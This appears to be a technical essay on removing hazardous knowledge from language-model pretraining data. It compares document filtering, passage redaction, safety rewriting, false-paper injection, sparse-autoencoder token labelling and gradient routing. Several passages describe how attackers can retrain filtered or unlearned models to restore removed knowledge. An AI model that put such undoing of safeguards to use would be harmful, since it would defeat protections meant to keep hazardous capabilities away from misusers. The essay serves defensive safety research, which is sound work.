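Cutting a passage leaves no sign of a gap. The last sentence now mentions "the extra water" as if the reader already knew about it, and the model trains on this as ordinary prose. One such sentence will do no harm, but many could teach the model false connections, for example that loaves keep for nine days because they bake for longer. A summary avoids the gap, but its writer has to decide how vague to be, and the one in the table reveals that the work starts the day before.

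Of these treatments, only rewriting the document also changes the last sentence, which contains the remaining clue. Rewriting loses harmless details (the nine days, the extra hour), and the rewriter may introduce mistakes. A developer who uses one of the other treatments could extend the label to cover the clue, but this would hide more harmless text.

### What a model keeps from text it only reads

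Rathi and Radford trained models with loss masking and with placeholders, using the same medical labels for both, so any difference between these models comes from the redaction method. They did not test cutting or summarizing passages.

Loss on medical text is a poor way to compare the two. A model trained with loss masking isn't trained to predict medical words, so it gives them a low probability even if it has learned something about medicine from seeing them in context. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave their largest models two medical exams. The filtered models scored around chance on both, so the exams could show little difference between treatments.

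Retraining showed a clearer difference between the methods. The researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model, and compared the amount of text this took with the amount needed to undo RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's representation of a topic. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model, the loss-masked model 3 times as much, and the placeholder model 13 times as much. An attacker would need more than four times as much medical text to restore the placeholder model as the loss-masked one. The loss-masked model apparently relearned faster because its input during pretraining still included the masked text.

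The loss-masked model still took about twice as much retraining as the document-filtered one. For medicine, keeping labelled text in the model's input without training on it therefore seems to have done less damage than training normally on the medical text that a document filter missed.

A practical advantage of loss masking is that large training systems may already support it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Beam, a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model from Reflection. Beam's stored training records include a loss mask alongside the tokens and document boundaries. The report does not mention using these masks for hazardous text, but a developer with such a system could presumably add hazard labels to them.

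### Phone numbers and explanations

Developers already redact personal data. Reflection, for example, scrubbed sensitive identifying details from all of Beam's pretraining data. It also removed duplicate text to make the model less likely to memorise particular sequences. The report gives no rule for how much personal data would lead Reflection to drop a whole document.

This kind of redaction is not designed to remove scientific knowledge, and Beam has a lot of it. Beam scored 61% on a 100-question test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models Reflection compared. The test's makers report that a score of 31% is better than the median expert biologist's.

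A phone number is much easier to redact than an explanation. It has a standard format, so a simple pattern-matching rule can find most phone numbers, and it's clear where each one starts and stops. Writers don't usually paraphrase a phone number later in the document, and the sentence "Call the office on [number]" still makes sense without the digits.

The most important difference is how much the surrounding text reveals. Let X be the hidden content and C the context that remains. The uncertainty left about X is

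H(X | C) = H(X) − I(X; C)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X without any context and I(X; C) is the amount of information that the context gives about it, both in bits. Seven random digits contain about 23 bits, and "Call the office on" reveals none of them. The baking technique might be one of only 16 plausible methods, which is 4 bits if all are equally likely. If the remark about extra water rules out 12 of them, 2 bits remain, and a guess is right one time in four instead of one in sixteen. A model that knows a lot about baking may also start with fewer than 16 candidates. The same will be true of a model that knows a lot of ordinary microbiology and encounters a gap in the veterinary thesis.

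### When a document is worth keeping

The earlier rule for choosing between keeping and dropping a document can include this leakage. Under that rule, the developer would give up λ harmless tokens to remove one hazardous token, and should drop a document of L tokens if its hazardous share h is above 1/(1 + λ). Now suppose the developer can redact the hazardous text, but the context lets the model recover as much as if a share q of it had stayed. Redaction then leaves the equivalent of qhL hazardous tokens, while dropping the document loses (1 − h)L harmless ones. Redaction is better if

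h < 1/(1 + λq)

The thesis has 1,240 hazardous tokens out of 80,000, so h is 1.55%. If λ is 1,000, the developer should not leave the thesis as it is, because h is above the 0.1% limit for doing so. If a model can infer 5% of the redacted text from context, the limit for redaction is about 2%, and the developer should redact the thesis and keep it. If the model can infer 10%, the limit falls to about 1%, and the developer should drop the thesis. The formula assumes that the labels are correct, and nobody knows q, the share a model can infer, for a real hazard. A modest change in q may reverse the decision.

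For phone numbers, q is close to zero, so redaction is the better choice under the formula even when a document is full of them. A developer might still mask personal details in documents that contain only a few and drop documents that contain many. A directory page reduced to names and placeholders is poor training text, and the detector is more likely to miss at least one number on a page that has a hundred.

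### Inferring a passage from what remains

Rathi and Radford's worry about loss masking is based partly on *Connecting the Dots*, in which a fine-tuned model identified an unnamed city from its distances to other places. The same worry applies to the other treatments whenever the remaining text contains hints about what was redacted.

The token-filtering results suggest that models can't easily reconstruct medicine from the text around the placeholders. The filter became more effective as the models grew. If reconstruction were easy, larger models should have been better at it, and the filter should have become less effective. The token-filtered models' answers to everyday medical questions also show little sign of reconstructed knowledge. An AI judge scored them ten to twenty times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's answers.

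Redaction would probably give less protection in the case of the thesis. Rathi and Radford's labelling method started from each clearly medical token and kept adding neighbours with any sign of medical content until it found no more. Their classifier learned from these labels, so it probably hid many of the closest clues as well. Much of what remained on an ordinary web page would have had little to do with medicine. A redacted section of the thesis, by contrast, would sit among almost 79,000 tokens on the same microbe, including the methods, results and discussion. The largest of the filtered models also had only 1.8 billion parameters, and the experiments on inference described earlier suggest that larger models are better at combining clues.

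Clues can also add up across documents. Suppose again that there are 16 candidates for a hidden detail, and that each redacted document rules out half of those remaining. A model that combined the clues perfectly would need only four documents to identify the detail. Many real documents would repeat the same clue, and a model may fail to connect clues that appear far apart in training. Even so, this accumulation is probably the best argument for dropping documents instead of redacting them. Dropping all four would remove every clue in them, though it would also remove more harmless text.

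*Connecting the Dots* can't show how serious the problem is, because its model had a much easier task. A closer test would redact an invented technique from many documents, using a different redaction method for each model, and check whether the models could describe it. The results would estimate q.

### Rewriting harmful text to add context

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried large-scale rewriting in *Safety Pretraining*. They wanted a model to learn about harmful subjects without learning to produce harmful text, and they argue that deleting that text would also remove useful information, such as historical facts.

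Educational web pages were first scored from 0 to 5 for safety risk. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, then rewrote the risky pages in one of 12 styles, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. It was told to put a disclaimer or context before any sensitive idea, explain why the material was sensitive, and make each sentence safe to read in isolation. This produced a synthetic dataset of more than 100 billion tokens.

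In one example, the original is a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were connected to racism. The rewrite adds moral context but loses some of the history. The part that Maini and colleagues print does not mention Duluth or 1920.

Besides rewriting text, Maini and colleagues filtered the data, turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and wrote educational texts with a moral lesson. The share of attacks that drew harmful output fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on standard tests of ability and a modest increase in unnecessary refusals. These figures are for all the measures together, so they don't show how much the rewriting contributed.

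Another part of the package was a special tag that marked harmful passages in the training data. The tagged passages stay in the data, so the model can still learn from them. When the finished model generates text, its software can favour continuations that make the tag less likely. This may help a company that controls how its model generates text, but someone with the weights could turn this preference off.

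Maini and colleagues rewrote passages to change how the text presented information while preserving the information itself. A developer filtering hazardous knowledge would have to remove the information, because a disclaimer in front of an accurate laboratory procedure does not stop the model from learning it. A rewrite that follows the original too closely could make the hazardous information easier for the model to recall, since Wei and colleagues found that a model recalled a biography from a name more easily after training on paraphrased copies than on exact repeats. Making each sentence safe on its own is also not enough, because ten harmless-looking sentences can together describe a procedure.

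O'Brien and colleagues found another reason to treat the two problems separately. They tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the unfiltered one to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and much easier to attack with examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works against behaviour that requires precise knowledge, such as giving scientific instructions, but not against general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. They caution that the models were small.

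### Replacing hazardous papers with false ones

A developer could go further and replace the hazardous information with errors. O'Brien and colleagues expected this to strengthen their document filter because they thought a model that had learned false information about a subject would be harder to retrain than one that had learned nothing about it.

The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the papers that the makers of WMDP had collected. In the first, readers without expert knowledge were not meant to notice the changes. In the second, Claude altered the text radically and filled it with references to high-school cell biology. They then mixed the false versions into the data for the late stage of training.

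The false papers did not substantially suppress the knowledge, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about biological threats. They seemed to slow retraining slightly when the researchers measured it with multiple-choice questions. They gave no benefit against the other attacks and sometimes made the model easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues had not expected this, partly because an earlier proof of concept at Anthropic had succeeded.

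False papers should not be able to teach correct facts, so the researchers suggest that text that sounded like biology made the models more familiar with the field's vocabulary and concepts, which helped them pick out plausible answers. They also suspect that the false papers did not form a coherent set of beliefs, because Claude rewrote each one separately and the errors in one might contradict those in another.

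The first explanation matters for ordinary redaction too, because a summary or a careful rewrite also keeps the vocabulary of a hazardous subject in the corpus. Familiarity with that vocabulary might only raise multiple-choice scores, which would make a redacted corpus look worse than it is, or it might also make the subject easier to learn later, which would be a real added risk. The experiment doesn't show which is true, and it used whole papers with deliberate errors, which are quite different from a thesis with one section summarised. Adding falsehoods would also be a poor choice for documents that the developer wants to keep for their accurate content.

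### How a model with gaps answers questions

A model that lacks knowledge of a topic may still answer questions about it without indicating the gap. When Rathi and Radford asked their placeholder model how to tell a cold from Covid, it described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. The loss-masked and document-filtered models also confused the illness with low temperatures. Asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected, the placeholder model said yes, then discussed therapy and empathy. The models seem to have substituted the nearest meaning they had learned.

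A confident but wrong answer may be acceptable when someone asks for help with a weapon, but it's dangerous when a patient asks about symptoms. Developers would usually prefer the model to decline, but it was not obvious that they could teach a filtered model to do so. Rathi and Radford point to earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity.

To test this, they fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse common medical questions in a single sentence and to answer general requests as usual. They tested the models on new examples of both kinds and repeated the training with three random seeds. The placeholder model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse general requests notably more often. The unfiltered model must therefore have answered at least about half of the medical questions,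 despite being trained to refuse them. The loss-masked model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one and did not refuse general requests. The document-filtered model refused general requests almost as often as medical ones.

The last result depends on the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused general requests and was only slightly behind the unfiltered model on medical ones. The placeholder model was still clearly ahead. Its lead is therefore stronger evidence for redacting passages than the document-filtered model's confusion is against dropping documents.

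Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal training is easy for a token-filtered model because it only has to separate words it has trained on from words it has not. Toxic text is harder to recognise because it uses familiar words in an unfamiliar way. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar words could also explain why placeholders worked better than loss masking, since loss masking leaves the medical words in the model's input. But hazardous microbiology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary microbiology, so it may be closer to the toxic case. The test also didn't measure whether the models refused harmless questions in neighbouring fields. The researchers took the general requests from a broad set of instructions after removing the medical ones.

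The filtered models could still distinguish medicine from other subjects, but they were much worse at distinguishing fields within it. A simple probe of their internals separated medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as a probe of the unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Rathi and Radford's probes for distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease did substantially worse on token-filtered models than on unfiltered or document-filtered ones.

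This would be a problem for a developer who redacts several subjects and wants a different response to each, such as a referral to a doctor for one and a flat refusal for another. The researchers conclude that filtering does not allow such fine control. But they tested subfields only on models with 61 million parameters, and larger models may do better, as they did at telling medicine from everything else.

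## How reliably and cheaply passages can be labelled

Every form of redaction needs labels that show where a hazardous passage starts and ends, and these are much scarcer than labels for whole documents. Rathi and Radford addressed this shortage by generating token labels automatically for a small sample of text and then training a small model to reproduce them.

### Labels from a model's internal features

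The automatic labels come from a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, most of which contribute to many concepts and so are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates this list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Because only a few features are active on any one token, many of them match a concept that a person can name.

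Rathi and Radford used a published sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on a later layer of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. To find the medical features, they had one Claude model write a short description of each feature and another decide whether the description was medical. They discarded features whose descriptions scored below 0.9 on a test of how well the description fitted the feature, which left 600.

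They then labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features activated on it at least four standard deviations above their average. Requiring only one feature would have been too lenient, because the descriptions vary in quality and some features cover health so broadly that they also respond to biochemistry. Others are narrow, such as one for research data on a single drug, Galafold.

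Finally, they labelled a token medical if it was next to a labelled one and at least one of the 600 features was active on it at all, and they repeated this until nothing changed. In "insert the catheter", perhaps only "catheter" passes the first test. If any of the features is active on "the", it is labelled in the first round, and "insert" can then be labelled in the second if it meets the same condition. Rathi and Radford chose these thresholds mostly by looking at the results.

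They could not label the whole corpus this way. By a common approximation, a model takes two operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it. Running all of Gemma 2 9B would therefore take about 18 billion operations per token, compared with 11 billion for training their largest model. They labelled only 128,000 documents, about three-quarters of them academic texts and the rest web pages. From these they drew 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, to train a much smaller classifier.

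The classifier needs context from both sides of a token, because a later word may determine whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. They joined the two models' internal representations of each token and fitted a linear classifier to them. If each model has 224 million parameters, as the paper seems to mean, labelling takes about 0.9 billion operations per token. That is roughly 8% of the compute for training a 1.8-billion-parameter model and 2% for one with 7 billion.

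### Comparing token and document accuracy

The usual score for such a classifier is again F1, calculated from precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. Rathi and Radford's final token classifier scored 0.894 on educational web pages it had not trained on. ModernBERT-Large, the off-the-shelf model that O'Brien and colleagues used for documents, scored 0.812 on the same task. Rathi and Radford's document classifier, built on the same pair of small models as their token classifier, scored 0.941.

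The two scores measure agreement with different references, so the difference between them doesn't mean that document labels are more trustworthy. The token classifier had to match labels from the sparse autoencoder, while the document classifier had to match Claude Sonnet 4's judgement of whether each document was explicitly focused on medicine. Rathi and Radford describe their token labels as systematically noisy and say that a good classifier should not match them perfectly. A classifier that corrected a mistake in those labels would get a lower score.

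The scores also measure different things. In the document score, a flagged page counts as fully correct even if half of it has nothing to do with medicine. The document filter's token-level precision was only about 50%, so its token-level F1 could not exceed about 0.67 even if it had caught every medical token in the corpus.

The damage from a single mistake also depends on the size of the unit. One wrong document label can remove a whole harmless thesis or leave in a complete hazardous account. A wrong token label affects only one token, and a stray word left in an otherwise hidden sentence is probably useless. But a token classifier makes many more decisions. If it wrongly hid 11% of a harmless 80,000-token thesis, only 8,800 tokens would be lost, but nearly every sentence could have a hole in it. Mistakes clustered in a few passages would damage the rest of the text less.

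Neither score predicts precision on a real hazard, because hazardous text is much rarer than medical text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is hazardous, and a labeller catches 90% of the hazardous tokens but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. More than 99% of what it flags would be harmless. The developer would lose only about 1% of the corpus, but the false alarms would probably be concentrated in ordinary microbiology and medicine.

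### Coarse and weak labels

A developer facing a new hazard may not have hundreds of suitable sparse autoencoder features. Rathi and Radford warn that autoencoders trained on small models may lack the variety to label harder subjects accurately, so they tested whether a token classifier could learn from coarser labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled either whole sentences or whole documents, and each token took the label of its sentence or document. The resulting classifiers agreed with token-level labels only slightly less often than a classifier trained on those labels. Filtering with the coarse-label classifiers was also only slightly worse at lowering a language model's medical performance while preserving its performance elsewhere, although the gap grew with model size.

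This works because the token labels do not all have to be right. Phrases such as "the results show" appear in both medical and non-medical documents, so the classifier learns that they don't indicate either kind. "Catheter" appears mostly in medical documents, so it learns to treat the word as medical. A developer could use the same method to train a passage labeller on the expert-selected papers behind the Deep Ignorance filter, without anyone marking passages. The method would be less reliable for a hazard that shares its vocabulary with harmless work. If every hazardous paper opens with a standard account of a virus, the classifier may learn to flag that account, unless the harmless papers in its training data contain many similar accounts.

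Rathi and Radford also tested poor-quality labels. They trained weak classifiers on top of a pair of 13-million-parameter models, used them to label fresh text, and then trained stronger classifiers on top of the 224-million-parameter pair using only those labels. The stronger token classifier did better than the weak one that had labelled its training data, but the stronger document classifier consistently did worse than its weak counterpart.

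One possible reason is that half of the training set contains about 64,000 documents but more than four million tokens, so random mistakes in the token labels have more chance to cancel out. The result suggests that a developer could start with a mediocre passage labeller and improve on it. But the weak labels came from a smaller model of the same design. Labels from another source, such as journal subject headings, would be wrong in other ways, and a larger classifier might learn those mistakes.

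The labellers in these experiments were also far more capable than the models being trained. Rathi and Radford point out that labellers with such an advantage become harder to find as models grow. A developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data, though recognising a hazardous passage may be easier than acting on it.

### Training that tolerates missing labels

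Another approach is to assume some labels will be missing and change how the model trains. Training calculates a gradient for every parameter, which determines how much to adjust it and in which direction. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed blocking or reweighting some of these adjustments depending on the text, so that labelled hazardous text mainly changes one chosen part of the network. The developer deletes that part after training.

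They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget domain was stories that mention trees, forests or woodland. They first added extra neurons to some layers. During training, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers on selected tokens in labelled forest stories, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons did most of the learning. They then deleted the new neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

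When every forest story was labelled, leaving those stories out of training was the method of removing knowledge that best withstood retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more knowledge than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing also worsened performance on other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

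Cloud and colleagues explain the result by what they call absorption. Training on labelled text builds features in the chosen part of the network. When the model later trains on similar unlabelled text, those features already help predict it, which reduces the pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. In another experiment, they routed only the token "California" to a single position in a model's internal representation. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that position too.

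They also tried a 0.7-billion-parameter model, routing just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons at first hurt the model's performance more on ordinary web text than on hazardous biology papers. After some repair, and retraining on two of those papers, loss remained 0.182 higher on the biology papers and 0.032 higher on web text. Most of the difference remained when the researchers excluded the 20 routed tokens from the measurement. Routing a very short list of tokens therefore affected a wider subject, but only modestly once the model had recovered.

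*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the method, which sorts text into three groups. Text confidently labelled as part of the forget domain can change only the parameters reserved for that domain. For text confidently labelled as harmless, the researchers switch those parameters off, so the model learns to work without them. Text whose label is uncertain trains the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. In their main experiments, they reserved 64 hidden units and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer.

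The third group matters for long works. A developer could route the laboratory section of the veterinary thesis, leave the surrounding chapters unlabelled, and rely on absorption for the stray sentence in the last chapter.

Shilov and colleagues measured how well this works when labels are missing by training models of up to 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained normally on those 144 million tokens. After the deletion, it performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same text would leave all 144 million tokens in the training data. Leakage was lower in larger models, though even the largest was tiny by current standards.

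The same researchers then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to filter out biology using one topic label per article. A weak filter dropped biology articles, and a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match each result. A higher figure means that filtering weakened the model more, which is the aim for biology but a drawback in the other columns.

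| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak document filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict document filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The figures are negative because the filtered models were trained on more general text with the compute that filtering saved. Gradient masking raised the compute slowdown for biology from roughly 20 or 25 to about 100. It damaged neighbouring subjects far less than the strict filter did, but much more than the weak one. Its effect was hardly more durable than the weak filter's, since an attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology-heavy retraining to restore the lost knowledge, compared with 85 million.

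These labels covered whole articles, which matters for the choice of unit because a document filter misses biology that appears in an article about something else. Here a change in training dealt with some of that biology without passage labels. The method does less about collateral loss. Across the range of error rates tested in the Spanish experiment, it removed more of the forget domain than filtering did unless the labels caught every Spanish story, but it also did more damage to English over most of that range.

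It is uncertain how far this carries over to real labellers, because the unlabelled stories were a random sample, while a real classifier's misses are clustered. The 20-word virology test and the Wikipedia test are closer to that situation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies systematic blind spots directly, in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it adds small trainable modules to a finished model, so it provides little evidence about pretraining. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) does cover pretraining, and reports an advantage for a related method in models of 400 million parameters when half of the tokens had lost their labels.

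Unlike filtering, these methods require the developer to train on the hazardous text. Before the deletion, the weights may contain knowledge that the developer would have to protect from theft. The developer could also use that version, for example by giving it to vetted scientists. In Shilov and colleagues' standard set-up, the pre-deletion model was poor at biology, matching an unfiltered model trained with 85% less compute. A looser set-up reduced the compute gap to 30% but removed somewhat less biology from the public version.

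### Passage labels only where they are needed

A developer can use different units for different parts of the corpus. Supporters of this mixed approach would exclude a source when nearly everything in it is hazardous, use a word list to pass most other documents, and label passages only in the documents that do not pass.

Their best argument is that this makes the faults of crude tests minor. If a flag from a word-counting rule only triggers a closer look, a false alarm uses some compute, but the harmless book stays in the corpus. The developer can therefore make the first test very sensitive.

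Labelling passages should take little compute compared with pretraining. In Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues used a word list to select about 8% of documents for a classifier to check, and those checks took only about 0.25% of the language model's training compute. Their entire filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. The classifier, ModernBERT-Large, has 395 million parameters, and Rathi and Radford's pair of models has about 450 million, so labelling tokens in the same documents should take a similar amount of compute. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest skipping the classifier for data where a stricter filter is worthwhile and adding checks where precision matters more.

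Escalation also reduces false alarms. In the earlier example, wrongly flagging 1% of harmless tokens would mean losing 1% of the corpus. If the labeller processes only the 8% of documents escalated by a word list, and these are of average length, the loss falls to about 0.08% and precision rises from just under 1% to almost 10%. In practice the gain would be smaller, since the escalated documents are the most easily confused with hazardous text.

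The weakness is that misses accumulate across the two stages. If the word list catches 98% of hazardous text and the passage labeller catches 90% of the hazardous text it receives, the pipeline catches about 88%. The word list is most likely to miss short texts, such as a forum post that describes something hazardous but uses only one listed term. A careful developer would run the passage labeller on a random sample of the documents the word list didn't flag, to find out what the list misses.

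The table lists suggested units for five kinds of material. No study has compared units on any of them, so the suggestions are based on reasoning, with some indirect evidence where noted in the last column.

| Material | First test | Unit to label | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | Subject heading, then word list | The paper; passages in long reviews | Most papers have one subject, and their sections depend on each other | Reasoning; O'Brien and colleagues tested document labels on academic text, mostly short records |
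| News sites | Word list | The article | Articles are short, and few contain technical detail | Reasoning; their filter removed a report on oil prices that mentioned Covid |
| Forums | Word list applied to the thread | The post, judged with its thread | Several people write one thread, and a reply may make sense only beside the question | Reasoning; most of their filter's removals from question-and-answer forums looked like mistakes |
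| Textbooks | Subject of the book | The chapter, then passages in flagged chapters | Hazardous pages may be a tiny share of a useful book | Reasoning only |
| Theses | Department or subject heading | The passage; the whole thesis if the hazardous work is its main topic | Later chapters repeat results, so a thesis about the hazard is hard to redact | Reasoning only |

Supporters of document labels can accept most of this table, since in three of its rows the unit is a document or close to one. They disagree with supporters of passage labels mainly about books and theses, where the passage labeller has to be good enough to justify keeping a work known to contain hazardous material.

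### What a human reviewer can check

A source list is short enough to check in full, but the reviewer has to judge each journal from a small sample of its papers. To check document labels, a reviewer would need about four minutes to read the average web page in the main Deep Ignorance corpus and more than four hours to read the thesis, so they would be tempted to skim long works, where a short passage is easiest to miss. A 300-token passage takes about a minute to read. A reviewer can't usefully check tokens one at a time, but can look over a page with the labelled words highlighted and notice if the highlighting starts too late or stops too soon.

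Checking precision is fairly easy at any unit. From a random sample of 400 flagged passages, reviewers could estimate the hazardous share to within about five percentage points, provided they judge the passages correctly. Recall is much harder to check. If reviewers read 3,000 random passages that the filter had passed and found nothing hazardous, they could be 95% confident that the true share was below 0.1%. A corpus of a billion passages could then still contain up to a million hazardous ones. Reviewers will learn more from passages that scored just below the threshold, or from the unflagged parts of documents in which the labeller had flagged something else.

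Short passages also lose their context. In the earlier baking example, the sentence "Leave it overnight, then mix it into the rest" could be the central step of the technique the developer wants to hide, but a reviewer who saw it alone would have no reason to object. Rathi and Radford's classifier has a similar limitation, because its input is too short to include something explained two chapters earlier.

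Reviewers should therefore see each passage within its section, along with the title of the work and any other passages the labeller flagged in it. This gives up some of the time saved by reading short passages, so the developer could reserve this kind of review for long works. The developer could also have two experts judge the same sample independently. If they often disagree about where a hazardous passage ends, the developer can't expect a classifier trained on their labels to find the boundary reliably, and would do better to label whole sections.
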